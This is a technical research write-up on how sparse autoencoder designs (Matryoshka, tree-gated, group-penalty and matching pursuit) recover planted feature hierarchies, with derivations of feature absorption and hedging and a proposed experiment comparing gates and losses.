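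The tilt also explains the patterns in the toy experiments. At 13 degrees, the activation of the parent's latent is 0.97 when the parent fires alone and 1.20 when the child fires too. It then contributes 1.20 × 0.97 = 1.17 along the parent's direction, which is 0.17 too much. A child's latent has to subtract the excess, so its direction needs a small negative component along the parent, which is the pattern Nabeshima could not explain.

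Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs at the same firing rates. The child's cosine similarity with the latent was about a quarter of the parent's, in both the encoder and the decoder, and the formula gives a ratio of 0.24. In an earlier post on hedging, Chanin and colleagues also derived the optimum exactly. If the latent points along $t\,d_P + (1-t)\,d_C$, the best t solves

$$p_{10}\,t^2 + (2p_{11} - p_{10})\,t - p_{11} = 0$$

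For the rates above, t is 0.81, which corresponds to the same 13-degree angle. The latent points exactly at the parent (t = 1) only if the child never fires. If the parent fires alone on 10% of inputs and with the child on 30%, the angle is 40 degrees, so the latent points almost midway between the two features.

The hedging paper then kept the single latent and varied how the second feature depends on the first. In every variant, the first feature fired on 25% of inputs.

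| How often the second feature fires | Latent for the first feature | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time, independently | correct | not needed |
| 20% when the first fires, otherwise never | contains some of the second | none |
| 20% when the first fires, otherwise 10% | contains some of the second | can remove the mixing |
| 10% when the first fires, otherwise 20% | contains a negative amount of the second | none |

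A sparsity penalty reduces hedging only if hedging makes the latent fire on additional inputs. This happens in the third row, where the second feature can appear alone and activate the latent, and raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the mixing. In a strict hierarchy, which is the case that matters for a planted tree, the child fires only on inputs where the parent's latent is already on. Mixing the child in therefore adds no firings, so a stronger sparsity penalty can't prevent it.

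With two latents, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the third and fourth rows, using the same coefficient of 0.001 at which the single latent had hedged. This supports the team's view that hedging happens because the SAE is too narrow. Even in the independent case, the single-latent SAE's decoder bias was wrong, as it contained 0.2 of the second feature's direction, equal to that feature's firing rate. The team points out that the bias behaves like a latent that is always on, which makes it a parent of every feature.

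Since squared error causes the problem, a different error measure might avoid it. The post tests the length of the error vector without squaring. For angles up to 45 degrees, the average is

$$p_{10}\sin\theta + p_{11}(\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$$

This curve has its lowest point at one of its two ends. Its value is $p_{11}$ at 0 degrees and 0.71 $p_{10}$ at 45 degrees. The lowest point is therefore at 0 degrees, the correct parent direction, if the parent and child fire together less than 0.71 times as often as the parent fires alone. The team's "snap loss" starts with squared error, which has a single minimum, and switches to unsquared error later in training.

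Snap loss recovered the correct latent in the single-latent tests with hierarchical, positively correlated and negatively correlated features. It failed on a parent feature that never fires without at least one of its 14 children, as we would expect from the formula. It also failed in a test with five latents and 20 features once the untracked features fired on 15% of inputs instead of 10%. It made no visible difference on language models.

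### Balancing the prefix losses

A short prefix thus reduces absorption and causes hedging. The weight β controls the trade-off. In the complete SAE, the child's latent can correct the parent's tilt when both features fire, but it can't do so when the parent fires alone, because the child's latent is then off. The full list's error therefore adds another $p_{10}\sin^2\theta$ to the loss and pulls the parent's latent back towards the correct direction. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best angle becomes

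$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta} \cdot \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

The table combines this with the earlier formula for absorption, at the rates of the four-feature design and a λ of 0.03.

| Prefix weight β | Tilt towards the child | Child relative to parent in the decoder | Absorption δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat SAE) | 0° | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.9° | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1 (standard) | 7.0° | 0.12 | 0.015 |
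| prefix loss only | 13.3° | 0.24 | 0 |

Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder vector, and absorption subtracts some. At a weight of 0.25, these effects nearly cancel in the encoder, so the parent's latent responds about equally with and without the child. But absorption doesn't change the parent's decoder vector, so that vector still tilts slightly toward the child.

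Chanin and colleagues proposed this kind of tuning under the name "balance Matryoshka SAE". They tested it on a parent feature that fires on 25% of inputs and three child features that each fire on 15% of the inputs where the parent fires. All four feature directions are orthogonal in a 50-dimensional space. The SAE has four latents, and its only inner prefix contains the first latent. They trained it on 100 million inputs.

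With β = 0, the parent's encoder had negative components along all three children, the usual sign of absorption. When the team trained the first latent only on its own prefix's error, which corresponds to an infinite β, the components were positive. At β = 0.25 they were close to zero, and the SAE was nearly perfect. The team started every run from the correct solution to keep the latents in the same order and make the heatmaps comparable. The runs therefore show which way each loss pulls a correct SAE, but not whether training from random weights would find the balanced solution.

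In a second test, the children had unequal firing rates (2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's firings), and no single β balanced all three. At 0.17, the best value the team found by hand, the parent's latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and showed slight absorption by the rarest. The formulas predict this split, because the tilt grows with the child's firing rate and δ does not depend on that rate. The team suggests learning a separate weight for each latent, but did not test this.

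With more than two prefixes, there are more weights to choose. For language models, the team set each prefix's weight to a constant multiple of the next longer one's. On Gemma 2 2B, a multiple of 0.75 did better on several measures than a flat or a standard Matryoshka SAE. With five prefixes, this multiple gives the shortest prefix 0.32 of the longest one's weight. Bussmann and colleagues tried weights proportional to the number of latents each prefix adds, which improved reconstruction but made absorption worse. With their usual five prefixes, that scheme gives the shortest only about 0.06 of the longest one's weight. The two results are compatible and suggest that reducing the weights of shorter prefixes moderately works better than reducing them drastically.

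### When the penalty removes the children

Zhang and colleagues instead ask when an SAE with nested training keeps the parent and loses the children. In their generator, each child is the parent's direction plus a residual of length α. For a flat SAE with k active children and a penalty of λ per active latent, keeping only the parent gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1).

For a Matryoshka SAE, they assume that the shortest prefix has one latent and that this latent points exactly along the parent. The later latents then only need to represent the residuals. Firing one of these costs λ and removes α² of the error, so it is worthwhile only if

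$$\lambda < \lambda_c^{Mat} = \alpha^2$$

With three active children and an α of 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for the flat SAE. Nested training would therefore lose the children at a weaker penalty, but below the threshold it would give the parent and each residual its own latent, which is the planted structure. The team notes that this result doesn't contradict reports that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, because those reports concern latents that fail to activate on some of their inputs.

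The threshold is conditional on the first latent's direction, and the team acknowledges that the generator alone doesn't guarantee it. In fact, hedging breaks the condition. For a family of K children, the single latent with the lowest error points along

$$v + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i$$

where $v$ is the parent and the $r_i$ are the residual directions. It contains a little of every child. With eight children and an α of 0.5, it is 10 degrees away from the parent, and the angle shrinks as the family grows.

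Because this latent already represents part of the children, dropping them adds less error. The error without any child latents is α²k(1 − k/K) instead of α²k, so dropping all k children gives a lower loss than keeping them all once λ exceeds α²(1 − k/K). With three of eight children active, this threshold is 0.16, so the published threshold of 0.25 is probably too high for small families. The size of the difference depends on β, since the full list's error pulls the first latent back towards the parent.

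### Prefixes that do not match the levels

In most of these tests, the experimenter knew the tree and could choose the prefixes to fit it. For the 20-feature tree, the post on hedging used prefixes of 3, 12 and 20 latents, which match the tree's levels. The first three latents found the three parents, but each also contained some of that parent's children. At the rates that Costa and colleagues use for this tree, and with equal strengths, a prefix of three has its lowest error when each parent's latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.20 with each child. Matching the prefixes exactly to the levels therefore prevents absorption but not hedging.

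Absorption can return if the prefix sizes poorly match the tree. If training fills the list in order of each feature's rate times its squared strength, the same tree's three parents come first, then the eight childless features, then the nine children. A single inner prefix of 3 to 11 latents would then separate every child from its parent. A prefix of 15 would also contain four children, which could absorb their parents. A prefix of two would leave out one parent, whose latent would then be in the same group as its children's latents.

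Each further level of a tree needs another prefix boundary. In a forest, a common child in one tree may contribute more to the reconstruction than a rare parent in another, so no single list of prefix lengths suits every tree. Adding many prefixes makes it more likely that a boundary falls between each parent and its child, but the short prefixes also add hedging. For the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, each with its own loss for reviving dead latents. Even the longest prefix has only a quarter as many latents as there are features, so some hedging is likely at every level.

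*SAE++* (2026), a study of visual concepts in multimodal models, offers a way to measure the mismatch. It treats the decoder directions in a prefix as orthogonal and compares the space they span with the space spanned by the concepts that the prefix should represent. On a planted tree, the experimenter knows the second space. A natural version of the measure is

$$\|P_{prefix} - P_{level}\|_F^2$$

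where each P is the matrix that projects onto one of the spaces, and the norm is the sum of the squared entries. For a one-latent prefix at an angle θ from the parent, this is 2 sin²θ, or about 0.11 at 13 degrees. The measure detects hedging and features at the wrong level, but it misses absorption. A parent's latent that has lost its child's inputs still has the correct decoder direction, and a prefix that contains both latents spans the same space whether or not the child's latent has absorbed the parent.

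Even with ideal prefixes, a latent's position in the list gives at most its level in the tree. Cao and colleagues object that Matryoshka SAEs don't identify which pairs of latents are parent and child.

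## Dictionaries constrained to a tree

In a tree-constrained dictionary, every latent below the top level has an assigned parent, a link that Matryoshka SAEs lack. Work on images from around 2010 enforced these links with a penalty, and several SAEs from 2025 and 2026 enforce them with a gate. Both approaches discourage full absorption, but partial absorption is harder to prevent.

### A penalty on whole branches

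Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, wanted the active latents on each input to form a rooted subtree, so that whenever a latent is active, all its ancestors are active too. Put the other way round, if a latent is off, everything below it must be off. Their penalty therefore works on groups. Each latent has a group that contains the latent itself and all its descendants, and the penalty adds up the sizes of the groups:

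$$\Omega(f) = \sum_{g} \omega_g \|f_g\|$$

Here $f_g$ is the vector of activations in group g, and $\omega_g$ is a positive weight. The norm $\|f_g\|$ is either L2 (the square root of the sum of squares) or L∞ (the largest absolute value). If every group contained a single latent, this would be the ordinary L1 penalty.

An L1 penalty treats each latent separately, so a parent's latent adds just as much to the penalty when a child's latent is already active. Under the group penalty, the parent's latent appears only in its own group and those of its ancestors. If the child's latent fires at 0.8, the L2 norm of the parent's group is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + f_P^2}$, which hardly changes as $f_P$ rises from zero, so the parent's latent switches on as soon as it is of any use. With the L∞ norm, $f_P$ can rise to 0.8 without increasing the penalty. A child's latent, in contrast, adds to its own group and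 to every group above it, so activations tend to become zero across whole branches.

To find the activations for an input, the program alternates between two steps. A gradient step on the reconstruction error gives provisional activations $u$, and a shrinkage step, known as the proximal operator, replaces them with the $v$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|u - v\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(v)$$

For an L1 penalty, the shrinkage step moves each activation towards zero by λ and stops at zero. Overlapping groups usually make the step much harder. Jenatton and colleagues proved that for nested groups and either of the two norms, one pass through the tree gives the exact answer, provided it handles every group after the smaller groups inside it. The pass therefore runs from the leaves to the root. In the L2 version, it multiplies each group in turn by

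$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda\omega_g}{\|v_g\|_2}\right)_+$$

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero.

For example, suppose a latent for "animal" has children for "dog" and "bird". Their provisional activations are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 respectively, λ is 0.4 and the weights are 1.

1. The "dog" group contains only "dog", which shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4.
2. "Bird" starts below 0.4 and goes to zero.
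3. The "animal" group now contains 0.3, 0.4 and 0, so its length is 0.5. The factor is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2, which leaves 0.06 for "animal" and 0.08 for "dog".

An L1 penalty with the same λ would have removed "animal" and kept "dog" at 0.4, leaving a child active without its parent. In step 3, the L∞ version lowers the largest activations until the total reduction is 0.4, which leaves both "animal" and "dog" at 0.15. If "dog" had started at 0.5, step 1 would have left it at 0.1. The L2 length of the "animal" group would then have been 0.32, which is less than λ, so the penalty would have set the whole branch to zero.

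For p latents in a tree of depth d, the pass takes on the order of pd operations, and a special version for the L2 norm takes only on the order of p. The hierarchy must be a tree, because a latent with two parents, such as one for "short", would belong to two groups, neither of which contains the other. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) reviews other methods for groups that overlap in this way.

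SAE latents can't have negative activations, which adds another complication. Jenatton and colleagues show that the shrinkage step then sets negative provisional activations to zero first and continues as before, but they warn that the result may break the tree rule. For example, if "animal" starts at −0.3 and "dog" at 1.0, "animal" becomes zero and "dog" ends at 0.2. The parent's provisional activation is negative when the child's latent already supplies too much of the parent's direction, so the rule can fail just when absorption has begun.

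The team tested the penalty on real images and text. They first removed noise from 12 standard photographs using a fixed dictionary of wavelets, which are wave patterns at several scales that form a natural tree. At a moderate noise level, the L2 version had a signal-to-noise ratio of 26.4 decibels, compared with 25.3 for L1, which is about a fifth less squared error. They also learned dictionaries from small image patches and used them to fill in missing pixels. Tree dictionaries had about 4% less error than flat ones of the same kind when half the pixels were missing, and about 9% less when 90% were missing. In a test on classifying newsgroup posts, the tree and flat versions did about equally well. These experiments are evidence that a tree helps reconstruct damaged images, but they had no planted dictionary, so they don't test whether the method recovers a true tree.

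### What the penalty does to absorption

The parent-child pair from the absorption proof offers a direct check, with all decoder directions of length one and all group weights equal to 1. As before, δ is the amount of the parent that the child's latent absorbs. When both features fire at strength 1, the parent's latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the child's has $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The parent's group contains both latents, and the child's group contains only its own, so the two versions of the penalty are

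$$\Omega_2 = \sqrt{(1-\delta)^2 + 1 + \delta^2} + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

$$\Omega_\infty = \max\left(1-\delta,\ \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

When the parent fires alone, both equal 1 whatever δ is, so only the inputs with both features matter.

| | L1 penalty | L2 groups | L∞ groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| True code (δ = 0) | 2.00 | 2.41 | 2.00 |
| Slight tilt (δ = 0.31) | 1.74 | 2.30 | 2.10 |
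| Full absorption (δ = 1) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

With L2 groups, full absorption has the highest penalty instead of the lowest, but the true code still doesn't minimize the penalty. The minimum is at a δ of 0.31, where the child's decoder direction tilts 17 degrees towards the parent and the parent's latent fires at 0.69 instead of 1. Raising the weight of the child's group reduces the tilt but can't remove it. A weight of 10 brings δ down to 0.06, but it shrinks the child's activation far more than the parent's.

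L∞ groups favour the true code here because the parent's latent costs nothing up to the strength of the child's latent, so absorbing the parent saves nothing. This depends on the strengths in the generator. If the parent is twice as strong as the child, the part of its activation above the child's level does cost something. The true code then costs 3 (in units of the child's strength), and a dictionary with a δ of 0.75 costs 2.5. For any ratio r of parent to child strength above 1, the cheapest δ is

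$$\delta^* = \frac{r^2 - 1}{2r}$$

In the 20-feature tree of Costa and colleagues, the strengths vary independently around the same mean, so the parent is stronger than the child half the time when both fire. Averaged over those strengths, the penalty is lowest when δ is about 0.14. An experiment with all strengths fixed at 1 would therefore make L∞ groups look better than they are. This penalty handles strong children easily, whereas they can distort the first latents of a Matryoshka SAE.

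All these figures assume exact reconstruction, which is a good approximation only when λ is small.

### Gating children by their parents

Cao and colleagues replace the penalty with a rule. Their Tree SAE divides its latents into levels, and an allocation vector for each level lists the parent of every latent in it. The parent can be in any earlier level. Latents without a parent belong to an imaginary root that is always on. If $a(i)$ is the parent of latent $i$, the final activation is

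$$f_i^*(x) = f_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f_{a(i)}^*(x) > 0]$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the same rule to plant a tree in their data, but they apply it to features instead of latents. Each latent's gate depends on its parent's gated activation, so a closed gate also turns off every latent further down the branch.

The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\| \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t - x \Big\|_2^2$$

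where $\hat{x}_t$ is the contribution of level t. Apart from a term that revives dead latents, this is the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE with one prefix per level and equal weights. There is no sparsity penalty, because each level keeps a fixed number of its largest activations.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the H-SAE, which has two levels and a more rigid structure. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE, with 16 or 64 sublatents, that works in a subspace of only four or eight dimensions. The small SAE runs only when its top-level latent is active, and it keeps only the most active sublatent. The loss includes the full reconstruction error and, with a weight of 0.1, the error of the top level alone.

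The H-SAE keeps one sublatent per parent, so it suits planted trees with mutually exclusive siblings but can't represent two siblings that fire together under the same parent. It also keeps a sublatent when the parent fires alone, usually with an activation close to zero. A scoring program therefore needs a threshold, because counting every positive activation as a firing would record many false children.

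### What a gate leaves open

For the same parent-child pair, adding a gate with only the full reconstruction error in the loss prevents full absorption but still allows partial absorption. At δ = 1, the parent's latent is inactive when both features fire, so the gate closes, the SAE outputs nothing, and the squared error is 2. At any δ below 1, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ, the gate is open, and the reconstruction is exact. Two latents are active at all of these lower values, so a limit on active latents doesn't distinguish between them either.

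A gate alone therefore does not determine the split between parent and child. At a δ of 0.99, the parent's latent fires on every input that has the parent, but its activation is only 0.01 whenever the child is present. Its recall and its coverage of the child are both perfect, yet it has lost almost all the information about the parent's strength. An L1 penalty would make this worse, because the penalty keeps falling as δ approaches 1.

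The range narrows somewhat when strengths vary. When the parent is weaker than δ times the child, the parent's latent shuts off, which also shuts off the child's latent and causes a large error. But at the strengths of the 20-feature tree, with a δ of 0.5, this happens on only 0.4% of the joint firings, so a parent's latent could lose half its activation with almost no effect on the reconstruction.

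With the level-by-level loss, the best solution has no absorption, because the first level's error rises with δ, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and no sparsity penalty offsets that increase. But the same loss brings back hedging. With equal weights for the two levels and the firing rates of the four-feature design, the parent's latent tilts 7 degrees towards the child, as in a standard Matryoshka SAE. In an H-SAE, the weight of 0.1 would reduce the tilt to about 1.3 degrees, but it would also reduce the amount absorption adds to the loss by a factor of ten.

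Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They analyse inputs that contain a single child concept and treat the two decoder directions as nearly perpendicular. Let $S_P$ and $S_C$ be the cosine similarities of the parent's and child's decoder directions with that concept. For exactly perpendicular directions, their approximate losses become

$$\mathcal{L}_{full} = 1 - S_P^2 - S_C^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{levels} = 2 - 2S_P^2 - S_C^2$$

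Since $S_P^2 + S_C^2$ can't exceed 1, the full loss is zero for any division of the concept between the two latents, including one in which the parent's latent represents none of it. The level-by-level loss excludes that outcome, but it is lowest at $S_P = 1$ and $S_C = 0$, where the parent's latent represents the whole child concept. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In a planted tree, inputs on which the parent fires alone limit how far the parent's latent moves toward the child, and the 7-degree tilt is the compromise. Their analysis has no such inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that a Tree SAE will recover a planted parent.

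Compared with a Matryoshka SAE, the gate adds explicit links and suppresses false firings of the child's latent. But when the parent's latent misses a firing, the child's latent can't fire either. If each latent on a three-level path misses 5% of the firings it should detect, and the misses are independent, the lowest latent can detect at most 86% of its feature's firings. A similar problem arises in a leaky hierarchy, where a child feature can fire without its parent. The SAE must then either miss the child or learn a parent's latent that also fires for the child alone.

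Some evidence from real data suggests that a gate is not enough. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained an H-SAE and five other designs on the outputs of image models. The H-SAE's parent and child latents reliably fired together, as the architecture requires. But their activation strengths were poorly correlated, and almost no child was more specific than its parent by the team's measure.

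Grandien and colleagues measure the rank correlation between a parent's activation and that of its most active child, on inputs where at least one child fires. They interpret a low correlation as soft absorption, in which a strong child gradually suppresses its parent. But if the generator for a planted tree draws parent and child strengths independently, even a perfect dictionary has a correlation of about zero. If child strengths scale with the parent's, the correlation would be clearly positive. Nobody knows how the true strengths are related in real data, so a low correlation there can't establish absorption by itself.

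### Known, wrong and learned trees

How much a successful test would prove depends on where the method's tree came from. In the easiest case, the experimenter supplies the correct tree. Because the latents start with random directions, this specifies only the tree's shape, which for the 20-feature tree is 11 top-level latents, three of which have three children each. Training then determines which latent represents which feature. Success here would show that the objective favours the right dictionary once the structure is known, but not that the method can discover the structure.

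If the three parents instead have four, three and two child latents, the total is still nine, but one planted child has no latent of its own. If the other latents stay correct, this adds about 0.09 to the average squared error, or 3% of the activations' average squared length. The two latents under the parent with too few could represent two of its children and leave the third unrepresented, or one of them could point between two children. For exclusive siblings with equal rates and strengths, both options give the same reconstruction error, so the result may differ from run to run. The extra latent under the parent with four will probably die or duplicate a sibling.

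A link can also be wrong without any visible damage. Let A and B be unrelated features, and let the tree place the latent for B under the latent for A. The gate should then keep B's latent off whenever A is absent. But A's latent can open the gate by firing very faintly on B, which takes only a small component of B in its encoder vector:

$$e_A = d_A + \varepsilon d_B$$

When B fires alone at strength 1, A's latent fires at ε and B's latent at 1, so the squared error is ε², or 0.0025 at ε = 0.05. The level-by-level loss hardly changes, and coverage is perfect even though the link is false. The only real drawback is that one more latent is active on those inputs.

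Training can't push the parent toward this solution, because a hard gate passes no gradient back to it. But if A's latent happens to fire weakly on B, the latent below it can learn B from those inputs. Cao and colleagues found a false link in their Tree SAE between a latent for times and one for political parties. That link fits this pattern, since the time latent fired only weakly on the political words.

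With the group penalty, the method can still use an unrelated feature misplaced as a child, but it shrinks the feature's activation twice as much. At strength 1, the feature has a penalty of 2 instead of 1, because it counts in both its own group and its supposed parent's. If the data are noiseless and the directions are orthogonal, the parent's latent doesn't help reconstruct the data and stays exactly at zero, so the active latents don't even form a rooted subtree.

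The hardest case is when the method must also learn the tree. Jenatton and colleagues tried 21 tree shapes on the image patches and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. They note that dictionary learning has no built-in mechanism for choosing a tree. They also expected the learned dictionary elements to fit whatever tree the penalty imposes. This is convenient in practice, but it means that a dictionary that fits the tree is weak evidence that the tree is in the data.

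The Tree SAE revises its links during training. For every possible parent p, the program sums the training loss over the inputs where p fires to get a capacity $C_p$. If p has $k_p$ children, each child's share is $C_p/k_p$. A greedy procedure makes the smallest share as large as possible by assigning children one at a time, each to the parent where its share would be largest. With capacities of 12, 6 and 2 and five children to place, the shares at each assignment are 12, 6, 6, 4 and 3, so the parents get three, two and no children.

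The program moves only dead latents, those that have not fired for 10 million tokens. It reallocates them every 3,000 steps at first and less often later. Halfway through training, it moves any that are still dead to the root, where no gate restricts them. In the team's runs on GPT-2 small, reallocation greatly reduced the number of dead latents. Reallocation wasn't designed to check whether a latent has the right parent, and a latent that fires under the wrong one stays where it is.

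Capacity also measures error, not the number of missing children. This difference does not affect the result on the 20-feature tree. Once the top-level latents are correct, the childless features leave no error and the three parents leave equal amounts, so the rule correctly gives each parent three children. The difference would matter if two parents fired equally often, but one had a single child active on 60% of its firings and the other had three exclusive children active on 20% each. Their capacities would be equal, so the rule would split four child latents evenly instead of giving one to the first parent and three to the second.

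*From Atoms to Trees* (2026) learns the links differently. It trains a series of SAEs of increasing size and assigns each latent a parent in the next smaller one, alternating between training the weights and updating the assignments. One term in the loss encourages the outputs of a parent's children to add up to the parent's own. This fits feature splitting, but in the 20-feature tree, parents fire without any child 40% of the time, so the term may conflict with the data unless some child latent represents the parent firing alone.

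### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test of a gated SAE or the group penalty on a planted tree. Cao and colleagues tested their design on language models, as did Muchane and colleagues. Grandien and colleagues note that comparisons with a known hierarchy typically use small synthetic datasets, and the studies they cite for this cover flat, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs.

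The most useful test would vary the gate and the loss separately, because a Tree SAE changes both at once. On the 20-feature tree, with the correct shape supplied, the calculations above predict four different results:

| | Full reconstruction error only | Error after each level |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | flat SAE: parents' latents silent when a child fires | Matryoshka SAE: parents' latents fire, tilted towards the children |
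| Gate | parents' latents fire, at a strength that varies between runs | Tree SAE: as for the Matryoshka SAE, with explicit links |

In the right-hand column, each parent's latent should have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with each of its children and fire about 15% more strongly when a child is present. A clear difference between the two cells in that column would mean that the gate affects recovery as well as the labelling of the links.

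Inputs from the 20-feature tree have only 0.36 child features on average, but a Tree SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents per level would have to allow a child on every input or on none. BatchTopK avoids this with averages of 1.0 and 0.36 latents per input at the parent and child levels. The SAEs without levels should get the same total of 1.36.

The baseline for the group penalty should be an L1 dictionary trained with the same solver, which would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the solver. Jenatton and colleagues solve an optimisation problem for each input, whereas an SAE computes its activations in one step, so any advantage over a flat SAE could come from the better solver. The comparison should cover both norms, use non-negative activations, and include parents that are weaker than, equal to and stronger than their children.

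Each gated SAE should then run with the correct shape, with a wrong shape such as four, three and two children, and with links learned from a random start. For the learned links, the planted parents should have different numbers of children, because a balanced tree would favour the Tree SAE's reallocation rule. Coverage will be perfect by construction in every gated run, so the comparison must use the share of planted links each SAE recovers and how strongly a parent's latent fires with and without a child.

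## Matching pursuit autoencoders on planted trees

A matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) differs from a flat SAE in how it computes activations, and it uses no assigned tree, nested prefixes or sparsity penalty. On the 20-feature tree of Costa and colleagues, it recovered the planted dictionary where other methods failed. On SynthSAEBench, where the data is far more crowded, an MP-SAE reconstructs very well but recovers features poorly.

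### One latent at a time

The encoder keeps a residual $r$, the part of the activation that it has yet to explain. At the start, $r_0 = a$. Each step then computes

$$l_t = \arg\max_i\, w_i^\top r_t, \qquad z_t = w_{l_t}^\top r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - z_t\, w_{l_t}$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent i. The step picks the latent with the largest dot product, uses that product as its activation, and subtracts its contribution. If the same latent comes up again, its activations add up. Training minimises the squared length of the final residual.

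*Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) describes a matching pursuit SAE as a TopK SAE with tied weights that selects its latents one at a time instead of all at once. Each step compares the residual with every latent, so a single step takes as much computation as the entire encoder of a flat SAE.

If the decoder directions have length one, each step leaves the residual at right angles to the latent just picked and reduces the residual's squared length by $z_t^2$. Extra steps therefore never make the reconstruction worse, and with enough steps the encoder can reconstruct anything in the span of its latents. But implementations don't always keep the lengths at one. In Chanin's sparser MP-SAEs the lengths drifted below one, and at a length of 0.9 a step removes only 81% of the component it should remove.

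Suppose a parent feature fires at 1.5 and its child at 1.2, and their directions are orthogonal. In the absorbed dictionary, the child's latent points midway between the two features.

| | True dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the parent's latent | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Dot product with the child's latent | 1.20 | 1.91 |
| Step 1 picks | the parent's latent, at 1.50 | the child's latent, at 1.91 |
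| What remains of the parent and child | 0 and 1.20 | 0.15 and −0.15 |
| Squared error after step 1 | 1.44 | 0.045 |
| Step 2 picks | the child's latent, at 1.20 | the parent's latent, at 0.15 |
| Squared error after step 2 | 0 | 0.0225 |

With the true dictionary, subtracting the parent leaves the child unchanged, so the greedy encoder reconstructs the input exactly in two steps. With the absorbed dictionary, it picks the child's latent first, which supplies 1.35 units of each feature. The parent's latent then fires at a tenth of the parent feature's strength, and some error remains. A flat encoder could use the same absorbed dictionary without error by firing the parent's latent at 0.30 and the child's at 1.70. The greedy encoder can't do this because it doesn't lower an activation once it has set it.

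Absorption therefore makes an MP-SAE somewhat less accurate only if it can take both steps and the relative strengths of parent and child vary. If it is limited to one step, the absorbed dictionary is far better. If parent and child always fire at equal strength, as in the four-feature design, the absorbed dictionary reconstructs both in one step without error and has the same loss as the true one.

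It also doesn't come from working down the tree, because the encoder picks the stronger feature first, and in the 20-feature tree the child is stronger than its parent on half of the inputs where both fire.

### Orthogonal between levels

The geometry that suits this encoder is conditional orthogonality. Costa and colleagues give every feature a level $\ell$ in the hierarchy and require

$$d_i^\top d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

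Conditional orthogonality allows features on the same level to overlap by any amount, whereas the usual assumption for flat SAEs is that all pairs are nearly orthogonal, whatever their levels. But conditional orthogonality also requires each level to have a subspace orthogonal to all the others, so the dimensions of these subspaces can't add up to more than D.

The condition matters because subtracting a parent also removes part of any child that overlaps with it. Suppose the parent and child in the example above have a cosine similarity of 0.3. The parent's latent still comes first, but at 1.86 instead of 1.5, and after two steps the true dictionary leaves a squared error of 0.12. The error is zero with a dictionary whose child latent points along only the part of the child that is orthogonal to the parent. That latent has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true child. Minimizing squared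 error therefore pushes an MP-SAE toward orthogonal levels even when the data don't have them.

### Four methods on the 20-feature tree

Costa and colleagues compared an L1 SAE (their "vanilla" SAE), a BatchTopK SAE, a Matryoshka SAE and an MP-SAE. They planted similarities of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 between siblings. The 11 top-level features count as siblings because they share the root as their parent. They trained each SAE on 15,000 batches of 200 inputs. All except the MP-SAE had a target L0 of 1.36, the true average. The error scores are medians over 10 runs, and the heatmaps show four runs per setting.

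| Planted similarity | L1 and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | absorb parents | two of the four runs shown fail; the others avoid absorption, but siblings become negatively correlated | exact recovery |
| 0.3 | absorb parents, capture some of the similarity | reduces absorption in some runs, misses the similarity | exact recovery |
| 0.6 | capture part of the similarity, best among children | misses the similarity | partial recovery, levels still separate |
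| 0.9 | degraded, some similarity among children | degraded | levels separate, siblings poorly distinguished |

On the team's two scores, the flat SAEs represent similarities within a level fairly well but confuse the levels, while the Matryoshka SAE separates the levels but represents similarities within them poorly. The MP-SAE does well on both scores until the siblings overlap strongly. At overlaps of 0 and 0.3, its activations also match the planted strengths, unlike those of the flat SAEs. The Matryoshka SAE's negative correlations are the hedging pattern seen in its other toy tests.

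The failures at 0.6 and 0.9 must come from learning the dictionary, not from the encoder. In this tree, only a parent and its own child ever fire together, and their features are exactly orthogonal. With the true dictionary, an inactive sibling's latent always has a smaller dot product than the active sibling's, so matching pursuit would pick the right latents at any similarity below 1.

One likely reason is that merging siblings adds little reconstruction error when they are similar. A single latent pointing at the average of three siblings with similarity ρ misses a share $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-\rho)$ of the active child's squared strength. That share is 67% at a similarity of 0, 47% at 0.3, 27% at 0.6 and 7% at 0.9. The team reports that at 0.9 the MP-SAE selects a single child per parent. Since only one child can fire at a time anyway, this presumably means that one latent represents several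 siblings.

### How fair was the comparison?

The MP-SAE kept picking latents until the norm of the residual fell below 0.05, about 3% of a typical feature's strength, or until the set of active latents stopped changing. With the true dictionary, this takes one or two steps and gives the right L0 without a target. During training, the MP-SAE could use as many latents as it needed, so it never had to give up accuracy for sparsity. The L1 and Matryoshka SAEs trained under a penalty that favors absorption.

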